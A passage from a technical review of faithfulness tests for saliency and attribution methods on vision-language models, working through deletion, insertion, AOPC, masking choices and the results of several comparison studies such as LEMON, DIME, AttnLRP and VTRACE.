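For the first ranking, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They add up to 2.5, so the AOPC is 2.5 / 5 = 0.50. For the deletion area, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.70, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. These add up to 1.5, and each covers a quarter of the curve, so the area is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

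The second ranking reverses the first, so reading its row from right to left gives the insertion curve for the first ranking. Restoring only the table gives 0.75, and adding the bottle gives 0.85. The insertion area of a ranking therefore equals the deletion area of its reverse, provided both tests use the same mask. Ky and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 for the first ranking. A random ranking should average about 0 on this measure, because its reverse is also random.

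Qin and colleagues put regions and words into one joint ranking and mask it in 20 steps. With one region and one word, the order can't affect the result. If the answer requires both, the scores are 1, 0 and 0 whichever is masked first, and the AOPC is 2/3. If either is enough, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the AOPC is 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the model. With more units the order does matter, but the model determines the lowest and highest AOPC any ranking can reach. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that comparing AOPC between models can mislead for this reason, and proposes a normalised version that accounts for these limits. Computing the normalised version takes a lot of computation.

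### Masks, amounts and scales

The choice of mask can change the outcome. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might lead a classifier to predict a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a heavily blurred image, which avoids sharp edges around the restored regions. This also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

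Ky and colleagues blur image patches in both tests and replace question words with padding tokens. They chose blur because black patches can make an image very unlike the model's training data. But blur keeps the picture's general colours, so even a correct map for a colour question may have a flat deletion curve. LIME's mean-colour fill similarly hides the effect of a red hydrant.

The mask used in the test may also differ from the one the explanation assumes. Ky and colleagues run integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline, so the attributions describe how the model's output differs between the photograph and a black image, but the test compares the photograph with a blurred one. Qin and colleagues use the same masking settings for LEMON and DIME. If the deletion test also uses those settings, it evaluates both methods on the kind of input they were fitted to, which gradient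 methods don't use to compute their attributions.

Deletion and insertion also test the model on different inputs. The early steps of deletion leave most of the photograph intact, while insertion starts from an input far from any normal picture. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. It also reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Changing the grid size in its own method improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

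A test called ROAR retrains the model on masked inputs so that they are less unusual to it. But the retrained network is a different model and may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

Another remedy is soft masking, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this for text-only language models. Suppose two methods both give "table" 0.9, but the first gives the other five words of the question 0.1 each and the second gives them 0.5 each. The first keeps 1.4 words on average and the second 3.4, so the second leaves the model with more information even though both rank "table" highest. The reverse test, which removes words with the same probabilities, also favours the second method because it removes more. A method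 that gave every word 0.99 would do well on both tests without identifying which words matter.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. In this example, a power of about 2.9 turns the second method's scores into 0.74 and 0.13, which also keep 1.4 words on average. They also run a version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values, because a model that loses one word can otherwise shift its attention to another, which can hide how much it relied on the first.

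Segmentation causes a similar problem in images. If the table region covers a third of the photograph and the bottle covers a fiftieth, masking the table hides more of the picture. Ranking regions by size alone could then score well on a test that counts masked regions instead of pixels.

Deletion results also depend on whether the target score is a logit or a probability. Suppose three regions each add 2 points to the logit of "glass", which starts 6 points ahead of the only competing answer. Masking them one by one lowers the logit by 2 each time, but the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, then to 0.881 and 0.5. When the model is very confident, a deletion test on probabilities may therefore show almost no change until late in the curve. Petsiuk and colleagues and Ky and colleagues use probabilities. Some of Qin and colleagues' AOPC values are above 1, which is impossible for a drop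 in probability, so they must be on another scale and can't be compared with AOPC values from probabilities.

A faithfulness test must score the same answer that the explanation is for, and it must account for the sign of each attribution. Ky and colleagues describe their target in one place as the tokens the model generated and in another as the correct answer, but these differ whenever the model is wrong. Qin and colleagues define a unit's importance as the absolute value of its weight and mask units in order of importance. In the example about bad breath, most attributions for "yes" are negative. If units are ordered without regard to sign, masking the most important ones should raise the score, which gives a correct explanation a negative AOPC.

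### Known answers, random weights and reruns

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the units. Explanation infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares with other measures, also tests the sizes of the attributions. It hides random sets of units, predicts each drop in the score by adding up the attributions of the hidden units, and averages the squared error. Suppose the answer needs both the region and the word, so the score drops by 1 whether the test hides one or both. Attributions of 1 and 1 predict the correct drop when either unit is hidden alone, but predict a drop of 2 when both are hidden. Attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct when both are hidden, but predict a drop of only 0.5 when one is. Which explanation scores as more faithful therefore depends on the masks the test uses.

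Tests with a known right answer avoid some of these choices. The synthetic task for DIME used labels generated by a rule, so the explanations could be compared with that rule. But a network can reach the right labels in another way, and a faithful explanation of it would then look wrong. Garreau and Mardaoui avoided this problem in their test of LIME by writing the model themselves, as a detector for a fixed shape, though a hand-written model may have little in common with a vision-language transformer. Qin and colleagues list a benchmark on synthetic data among their contributions but report no results from it.

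Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, working from the output back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp and convincing pictures, failed this check because its maps stayed similar even with many layers randomised.

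Attention rollout would fail part of the check on LXMERT. It uses only the attention weights, so randomising the answer classifier would scramble the answers but leave the map unchanged. TAM would probably pass, because it multiplies the image vectors by the output layer's weights. But the final vectors it uses have no effect on the answer, as the previous section explained, so passing the check is only a minimum requirement. Qin and colleagues also set out to compare explanations of untrained and trained models, but they describe only shifts that could plausibly occur and give no measurements.

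Rank agreement across reruns measures how stable an explanation is. The usual measure, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units. With four regions, swapping the top two between runs gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.8, although most readers would only notice the first swap.

Low agreement between repeated runs is a good reason to distrust a single map, but high agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Any method without randomness scores 1 however wrong its ranking is, even one that always ranks the centre of the picture first.

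### LIME as the standard for another explanation

Some researchers judge one explanation by its agreement with another. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a system that answers a question and then writes a sentence to justify the answer, with some of its nouns linked to objects in the picture. The system is not a transformer, but its test would work on one. To check whether the linked objects had influenced the answer, they ran LIME with 256 random masks, which hid each object's features with a probability of 0.4. They kept the one, two or three objects that LIME selected and calculated

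score = Σ |wᵢ| · max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σ |wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is LIME's weight for object i, and vᵢ is that object's feature vector. The maximum runs over the objects j that the sentence links to, so each of LIME's objects is credited for its similarity to the closest linked object.

Wu and Mooney's full system averaged 0.69 with one LIME object, 0.71 with two and 0.68 with three. They conclude that the sentences refer to objects that influenced the answer. But this assumes that LIME found those objects, which is the kind of claim a faithfulness test should check. If LIME and the sentence both point to the table when the model used the bottle, the score is high even though both explanations are wrong.

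The formula can also give a high score to a sentence that misses the object LIME weights most. Suppose LIME gives the table a weight of 3 and the bottle a weight of 1, the sentence links only to the bottle, and the two objects' features have a similarity of 0.6. The score is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.70, about the same as the system's average. A sentence that linked to every object in the picture would score exactly 1. Wu and Mooney's sentences linked only 1.6 words on average, so they gained little from this, but a comparison with randomly chosen objects would have shown how much of the system's 0.7 average comes from general similarity between objects.

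The second test compares the Grad-CAM map for the answer with the Grad-CAM map for the sentence. Their average cosine similarity was 0.38 after training on randomly selected human explanations, 0.45 after training on explanations that already had high similarity, and 0.56 when training also rewarded the system for increasing similarity. Training for higher similarity therefore worked, but the increases can't independently confirm that the sentences became more faithful, because the training and the test used the same measure.

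### When the question is enough

Ky and colleagues object to deletion and insertion tests for VQA altogether. In May 2026 they argued that these tests fail when the question alone supports the answer, because masking the right region then changes nothing. In one example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and the explanation is a box that a person drew around the racket. The deletion curve is almost flat, so the box scores poorly.

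In the extreme case, a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 if it has either the image or the question. If the test leaves the question intact, the score stays at 1 however much of the image is masked. The area under the deletion curve is then 1, the worst possible value, even for a map that marks exactly the right region. The area under the insertion curve is also 1, which is the best possible value, even for a random map.

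The flat curve may be correct. If the region wasn't necessary for the answer, a map that highlights it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the model used the image. The box around the racket doesn't refute this, since it records where a person would look and not what the model used. But a flat curve can arise in two ways, and this interpretation fits only one. Two measures from work on text, which Shanklin and colleagues also discuss, distinguish them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the highlighted units, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

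| What the model does | Score with neither, region only, word only, both | Comprehensiveness of the region | Sufficiency of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts either | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the image | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

When deleting the highlighted image region barely changes the model's confidence in its answer, the model may be ignoring the image, in which case the explanation map's bad score is correct. But the region and a word in the question may each be enough to support the answer, and then deletion misses the region's role because the model can still rely on the word. Only a run with the question masked can tell these two cases apart. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between such measures depends on what the explanation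 is meant to show. Deletion is a fair test of whether the model needed the region to answer, but a poor test of whether the region supported the answer.

LXMERT reached only 8% accuracy on VQA without the question, so the image alone is rarely enough. Many flat curves probably come from questions where the model hardly needed the image, which supports the reply.

In the extreme case, every map gets the same two areas, so a good map also doesn't rank below a bad one. When scores are averaged over a dataset, questions like this make it harder to tell explanations apart but don't reverse their ranking.

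Ky and colleagues found evidence that the problem is serious when they tested nine methods, including a random baseline, on three generative models and three datasets. They ranked the methods once by masking image patches and once by masking question words, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation. This is the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was −0.06 (p = 0.92), which means the rankings agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs and disagreed on 19.

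The two rankings were expected to agree if the tests measured faithfulness. But a method can be good at finding image regions and bad at finding words, particularly if it was designed to draw maps, so the rankings could differ even if the tests do measure faithfulness. The correlation between the rankings was 0.22 (p = 0.48) on RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and 0.50 (p = 0.08) on MMStar, which is harder to answer without the image. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about half the time for RePOPE and about 8% of the time for MMStar. The higher correlation on MMStar fits the redundancy argument, but with only nine methods the estimates are imprecise, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two datasets.

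Some of their detailed results support the view that image masking can fail to distinguish between methods. For Qwen2.5-VL, the insertion area minus the deletion area was between −0.005 and 0.008 for all nine methods on every dataset, so the order in which patches were inserted or deleted made almost no difference. Either redundancy or an error in matching the maps to Qwen's image patches could explain this. Qwen's accuracy with the whole image blurred would help to decide between these explanations.

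Another result casts doubt on the text rankings. A random ranking should average about 0, apart from rounding, but the random baseline for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE averaged −0.633 when the test masked question words. The software may have used the same random order for many questions. RePOPE's questions are worded almost identically, so a fixed order could leave the decisive word until last nearly every time. Whatever the cause, redundancy may not explain all of the disagreement between the two rankings.

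### The synergistic faithfulness score

Ky and colleagues' alternative masks regions and words together and measures their interaction. They start from the Shapley interaction index, but it averages the four-term difference over far too many backgrounds to compute exactly, so they simplify it twice. They treat the top share k of the regions as one unit, Iₖ, and the top share k of the words as another, Tₖ. They also keep only two backgrounds, one with everything else visible and one with everything else masked:

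D(k) = f(I without Iₖ, T without Tₖ) − f(I without Iₖ, T) − f(I, T without Tₖ) + f(I, T)

R(k) = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, nothing) − f(nothing, Tₖ) + f(nothing, nothing)

I and T are the full image and question, and "nothing" is a fully masked input. D is computed by deleting the top units and R by restoring them. The synergistic faithfulness score is the average of the areas under D(k) and R(k).

Each value of k requires three new model runs for D and three for R. The full input and the fully masked input need one run each, and their scores are reused for every k, so K steps require 6K + 2 runs, or 62 for ten steps. Ky and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds per question.

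A validation test compared the score with an exact interaction index for a simplified version of each input. The top regions formed one player, the top words formed another, and the remaining regions and words were split into six mixed groups, each also a player. Eight players have only 256 combinations, so the index can be computed without sampling. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 on 200 image-question pairs and four of the methods. The exact version took 281 seconds per pair.

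The correlation between the score and the baseline is good evidence that two backgrounds can stand in for many. It is weaker evidence that the score measures faithfulness, because the baseline uses the same groups of top units and the same interaction formula. The correlation was 0.90 even for random rankings, which contain no information about the model. The agreement must therefore be largely about which questions involve strong interactions. The two measures could still disagree about which explanation of a given question is best. Correlating them across explanation methods on the same question would be a more direct test.

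The toy case shows where the shared part comes from. When k reaches 1, the top units are all the units, and D and R both become

f(I, T) − f(I, nothing) − f(nothing, T) + f(nothing, nothing)

If the region is the whole image and the word is the whole question, this is +1 for synergy and −1 for redundancy. The ranking doesn't affect it, so this part of the score measures the model and the data. Random rankings averaged 0.073 overall and the best method only 0.102, which fits this. The average for random rankings ranged from 0.022 to 0.172 across models and datasets, so a higher score for one model doesn't mean its explanations are more faithful. Comparing methods on the same model and questions removes the shared part, and Ky and colleagues' statistical analysis does this by measuring every method against the random baseline.

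The rest of the score depends on the ranking, but a better ranking can score worse. Suppose the toy case also includes the wall and the word "is", neither of which affects the answer. A correct explanation ranks the table region and the word "table" first, and a wrong one ranks the wall and "is" first. D and R are equal at every step in this example.

| What the answer needs | Ranked first | k = 0 | k = ½ | k = 1 | Average |
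|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (synergy) | Table region and "table" | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Both (synergy) | Wall and "is" | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Either (redundancy) | Table region and "table" | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Either (redundancy) | Wall and "is" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |

The correct explanation scores higher than the wrong one under synergy. It scores lower under redundancy because it finds the redundant pair sooner and the score counts redundancy as negative. Deletion with the question intact would at least have scored the two maps equally. Ky and colleagues correctly say that a high score requires finding synergistic features, but this makes the score a measure of how well a method finds synergy and doesn't solve the problem of redundant questions that motivated it. Reporting questions with positive and negative values at k = 1 separately would show how often this matters.

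The score also uses probabilities, which can create interactions that are absent from the logits. Suppose the region and the word each raise the logit of "glass" by 4 points relative to a single competing answer, with no interaction between them. If "glass" starts 6 points behind, its probabilities with neither input, one input and both inputs are 0.002, 0.119 and 0.881, and the four-term difference is +0.64, which would count as strong synergy. If it starts 2 points behind, the probabilities are 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998, and the difference is −0.64, which would count as strong redundancy.

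## What side-by-side tests have found

At least five papers report tests of this kind on several explanation methods. Four of them also introduce a new method, and in three of those the new method came first on most of the scores. The papers use different models, data and masks, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the results do show whether the same methods keep doing well.

### Attention methods on LXMERT

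In 2021, Chefer and colleagues compared their relevance updates with five other methods on 10,000 random questions from the VQA validation set. They masked image regions and question tokens in separate tests and recorded LXMERT's accuracy as they masked more of the input. A good ranking gives a small area under the accuracy curve when the highest-ranked regions or tokens are masked first and a large area when the lowest-ranked are masked first, so a larger difference between the two areas is better.

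Among the competing methods, partial LRP uses relevance propagation only to weight the heads of the last attention layer. Transformer attribution, the same group's earlier method, combines relevance propagation with gradients in every self-attention layer.

| Method | Image: top first | Image: bottom first | Difference | Question: top first | Question: bottom first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
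| Relevance updates | 51.1 | 63.2 | 12.1 | 21.6 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
| Transformer attribution | 52.8 | 61.5 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 48.2 | 26.6 |
| Partial LRP | 52.8 | 60.9 | 8.1 | 24.2 | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 54.2 | 61.3 | 7.2 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 5.8 |
| Rollout | 57.2 | 58.6 | 1.4 | 39.3 | 32.1 | −7.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.2 | 60.1 | 0.9 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 3.9 |

On LXMERT, the relevance updates led clearly on the image but by only half a point on the question. Part of the image lead comes from comparing them with methods not designed for LXMERT's cross-modality layers. Transformer attribution, an older method, had no rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues gave it only the last cross-attention map in the image test. On VisualBERT, which has only self-attention, transformer attribution was slightly ahead on the image (18.8 against 18.5), while the relevance updates led on the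 question (21.1 against 15.8).

Rollout's −7.2 means that reversing its ranking of the question's words would have worked better. LXMERT lost accuracy faster when the test masked the words ranked least important than when it masked those ranked most important.

The image and question tests largely agreed about which methods were better, putting 14 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order on LXMERT and 13 on VisualBERT. Masking one input at a time therefore doesn't always produce contradictory rankings, as it did in Ky and colleagues' tests on generative models, where the image and question tests agreed on only 17 of 36 pairs. However, all six methods here start from attention weights, and a good way of combining them may well help with both inputs.

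### LEMON, DIME and MM-SHAP

Qin and colleagues ran the main comparison of methods that need only a model's scores. They explained LXMERT's and CLIP's answers to VQA 2.0 questions, ranking image regions and words together. They measured the effect of deletion with AOPC, stability as the rank correlation between repeated runs, and size as the number of regions and words with a non-zero score.

| Model | Method | AOPC (± standard deviation) | Stability | Size | Model calls (thousands) | Seconds |
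|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 ± 0.652 | 0.55 | 29.0 | 263.6 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 ± 0.392 | 0.60 | 19.6 | 5.1 | 20.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 ± 0.483 | 0.69 | 25.5 | 103.6 | 30.7 |
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 ± 2.859 | 0.92 | 21.6 | 180.9 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 ± 2.838 | 0.68 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 ± 2.533 | 0.72 | 25.2 | 96.0 | 9.8 |

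The paper doesn't give the number of questions, which is needed to judge these differences. The number was probably 200, because nine of the paper's ten average explanation sizes are exact multiples of 0.005, or 1/200. With 200 questions, the standard error of DIME's lead over LEMON on LXMERT would be about 0.05, which is larger than the 0.039 lead, so the two are roughly tied. Both beat MM-SHAP by more than seven standard errors.

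On CLIP, the same calculation gives standard errors of 0.27 to 0.29. DIME leads LEMON by 0.18 and MM-SHAP by 0.52, so the order of the three is uncertain. The calculation treats the methods' scores as independent. Since all three explained the same questions, the true standard errors could be smaller, but the paper doesn't report the differences question by question.

The standard deviations of the AOPC scores on CLIP are more than twice the means. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the explanations would have a negative AOPC, which means that masking the top-ranked units raised the model's score on average. Qin and colleagues rank units by the absolute size of their weights, which could produce these negative values.

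MM-SHAP may also have been at a disadvantage. LEMON and DIME used the same superpixels and masking settings, while MM-SHAP ran with its designers' recommended settings, which divide the image into square patches. Qin and colleagues also tuned LEMON's settings separately for each model on held-out data.

No method was consistently the most stable. DIME was the most stable of the three on CLIP and the least stable on LXMERT. Qin and colleagues attribute LEMON's variation to the random masks and to the sparse fit, which can select different units from run to run when units are correlated. They suggest combining several runs.

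### How much cheaper LEMON is

On CLIP, LEMON made 35 to 67 times fewer model calls than DIME and MM-SHAP. On LXMERT, it made about 51 times fewer calls than DIME and 20 times fewer than MM-SHAP. LEMON was two to eight times faster than DIME, but only 1.3 times faster than MM-SHAP on CLIP and 1.5 times faster on LXMERT. Qin and colleagues claim the 35 to 67 range without limiting it to CLIP, and the two to eight range without limiting it to DIME.

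The reported model call counts look wrong. Qin and colleagues ran LIME separately on the image and the question, and they report 324,000 calls in total on CLIP but only 3,400 on LXMERT, although the procedure is the same. LEMON drew 800 masks per explanation, but the paper lists 2,700 calls on one model and 5,100 on the other.

A counter that nobody reset between questions would explain this. Its readings would rise in equal steps, so their standard deviation would be about 57% of their mean, as it is in all six rows of the table. Over 200 questions, the average reading would be 100.5 times the true count per question. Dividing by 100.5 gives 27 calls for LEMON on CLIP and 51 on LXMERT, which is plausible if each call processed a batch of masks. It also reduces LIME's count on CLIP to 3,200, close to the LXMERT figure. DIME's 264,000 calls on LXMERT would become about 2,600, each perhaps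 covering many masked inputs.

If this is the cause, the ratios between LEMON, DIME and MM-SHAP still hold, because the error multiplied all their counts equally. But the absolute counts would be far too high to use for estimating the cost of explaining a commercial model.

### LIME and SHAP on one input at a time

The same paper reports results for LIME and SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, with only one of the two inputs masked.

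| Model and input | LIME: AOPC | SHAP: AOPC | LIME: stability | SHAP: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image | 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| CLIP, text | 2.80 | 4.12 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LXMERT, image | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| LXMERT, question | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

These AOPC values are not comparable with the joint ones because the test removes a different part of the input. On CLIP, three of the four are higher than DIME's 1.279, and on LXMERT all four are less than a third of DIME's 1.412. CLIP's text also contains the candidate answer, so masking it can destroy the match that the score measures.

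Each row, however, compares LIME and SHAP on the same test. SHAP was better on the text for both models. On the image, LIME was far better for CLIP, and the two tied for LXMERT. A modest sample of masks covers the few words in a question well, but an image has more units, and SHAP's image rankings on LXMERT hardly agreed from one run to the next.

### Eight methods on generative models

Ky and colleagues compared eight gradient and attention methods and a random ranking on three small generative models: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and InternVL-3.5 (2 billion). They used all the questions in RePOPE and two multiple-choice datasets, CVBench and MMStar. The table shows each method's synergistic faithfulness score, averaged over the models. The last column shows each method's lead over the random ranking in a regression that accounts for differences between models,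 datasets and questions.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Relevance updates | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.016 |
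| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Token Activation Map (TAM) | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0 |

The overall scores have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14 across questions, so AttnLRP's lead over random is only about a fifth of its own standard deviation. With thousands of questions, even the lead of 0.008 is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the explanation of a particular answer is good.

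The order of the top three methods depends on how the datasets are weighted. With equal weights, the relevance updates and rollout each average 0.109 and AttnLRP averages 0.107. Four methods beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of model and dataset: AttnLRP, rollout, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The relevance updates beat it in eight and tied with it in the other.

Most of the difference between methods comes from InternVL. AttnLRP's lead over random averaged 0.060 on that model, 0.016 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.014 on LLaVA-1.5. It isn't clear which version of InternVL was tested, because the paper's main text names InternVL-3.5 but its appendix lists the checkpoint as InternVL2-2B.

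Rollout's high score is odd because rollout gives the same map whichever answer is being explained. The attention in these models may already lead to the right evidence, or the score may not reward an explanation for being specific to the answer. Explaining both the chosen answer and the runner-up on the same questions would help decide between these possibilities, because AttnLRP's ranking would change between the two answers while rollout's would stay the same.

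Ky and colleagues tested some methods in weakened versions. They left out AttnLRP's γ-rule for the image encoder because it produced invalid numbers, so AttnLRP might do better with a working version of the rule. They computed integrated gradients with only five steps. Their Grad-CAM used the same code as their LLaVA-CAM but without averaging over noisy copies of the photograph. It scored slightly higher, so the averaging added computation without improving the result.

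Ky and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-CAM and TAM highlight whatever stands out in a picture. In one of their examples, the question is about a person at the edge of a boat, but both methods mark the cattle in the middle. They also say the gap between these methods and the attention-based ones widens sharply on MMStar. Their figures support this for LLaVA-CAM, which trailed AttnLRP by 0.017 on RePOPE and 0.026 on MMStar, but TAM's deficit fell from 0.026 to 0.015.

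### When the test masks only the image

The methods rank differently on image-only tests. The next table averages Ky and colleagues' scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL on CVBench and MMStar. It leaves out Qwen2.5-VL, where masking the image in different orders made almost no difference, and RePOPE, where random rankings of the question's words got an implausible score on LLaVA-1.5. The first two columns show insertion area minus deletion area.

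| Method | Image only | Question only | Synergy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance updates | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| AttnLRP | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| TAM | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

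Rollout was the best method for image regions but no better than chance for words. Input times gradient showed the same pattern. AttnLRP was much stronger on words, and only the relevance updates did well on both. Much of the contradiction between the two rankings may therefore reflect real differences between the methods rather than a failure of the tests.

They also say that methods such as TAM and LLaVA-CAM gain an unfair advantage in image-only tests by picking out salient objects. On these two models, neither method had this advantage, since neither beat a random order of patches.

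The flat results for Qwen2.5-VL look less inevitable beside another paper from 2026. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, ran image-only tests on the same 3-billion-parameter model with 1,000 pictures from each of three datasets. They scored the log-likelihood of the model's own response on a scale where the original photograph gives 100 and a blank one gives 0. These are the results on two of the datasets when the test has removed or restored 30% of the pixels:

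| Method | COCO captions: deletion (lower is better) | COCO captions: insertion (higher is better) | OpenPSG: deletion | OpenPSG: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 50.3 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 35.9 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 | 58.5 | 39.7 |
| Rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 | 59.3 | 24.4 |
| TAM | 73.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 30.9 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 | 68.7 | 10.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 | 76.6 | 16.1 |

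One method adds up the direct contribution each image token makes to the answer's logit through the attention layers. It needs no backward pass because it was designed to run during training.

The order in which the test masks the image clearly matters here, so the model can't be the whole reason for Ky and colleagues' flat scores. But the tasks differ: COCO captions describe a picture, and the OpenPSG dataset is about relations between objects in a scene, so the responses probably depend more on the image than a one-token answer does. Gong and colleagues also put pixels back onto a blank canvas instead of a blurred picture. An error in matching maps to Qwen's patches is still possible.

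AttnLRP beat rollout in all four columns, but rollout was ahead in Ky and colleagues' image-only tests on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL. On insertion, TAM beat rollout on both datasets and nearly matched AttnLRP on the captions, but on deletion it was far behind both methods. Its filter for isolated bright spots may help with insertion, if that test does favour more spread-out maps.

### Reasoning answers on Qwen3-VL

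Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In September 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested eight methods on such responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. Their own method, VTRACE, starts from a matrix W of direct contributions, in which each entry says how much an earlier token contributed to a later one. A region may affect the answer through words the model has already written, so VTRACE adds up the contributions along every path:

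R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and γ, which is 1 by default, sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because each token influences only later tokens. VTRACE then masks the image alone, the question alone, and both together to compute Shapley values for the image and the question, each as a whole. It rescales the image scores so that the image's share of the total matches its Shapley share.

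Most of the competing methods come from work on text-only models. ReAGent replaces tokens and measures how the output changes, and HETA uses second derivatives. IFR measures contributions between tokens layer by layer, while FlowTracer and FlashTrace trace these contributions through the reasoning text. The results below are for MMStar, which Ky and colleagues also used.

| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and question: insertion | Image and question: deletion |
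|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| IFR | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| FlowTracer | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.506 | 0.226 |
| Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| HETA | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |

VTRACE came first in every column on all six benchmarks. For image-only insertion, AttnLRP, FlashTrace and rollout were each second on two benchmarks. When methods are ranked by insertion minus deletion on MMStar, the image-only test and the joint test, which also includes the words, put 25 of 28 pairs of methods in the same order. The biggest difference is for HETA, which was last in the image-only test but sixth in the joint test.

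AttnLRP again beat rollout in Yuan and colleagues' image-only test, although rollout had beaten AttnLRP on the same benchmark in Ky and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and explained different targets. Ky and colleagues explained only the answer token, while Yuan and colleagues explained the whole response, with the reasoning text held fixed. Their score is the likelihood of an average token in that response, so it depends on the wording as well as the answer.

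The test also favours VTRACE because it ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Unlike VTRACE's scores, AttnLRP's can be negative, so tokens that made the response less likely can end up near the top of AttnLRP's ranking and worsen its results. Yuan and colleagues also adjust each curve so that it can only move in the expected direction, which gives even a random ranking a larger insertion area than deletion area. Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell whether ReAGent's 0.05 gap on the image means anything.

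The VTRACE ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is more informative than the ranking. When VTRACE counted only direct contributions, its average joint insertion fell from 0.61 to 0.47, below rollout's 0.53, and its deletion area rose from 0.19 to 0.27. Removing the rescaling between image and text changed these scores by only about 0.01. Tracing evidence through the words the model has already written therefore seems to matter a great deal for long answers.

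VTRACE was also fast, taking about a quarter of a second to explain a full response. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

### Methods that have not met

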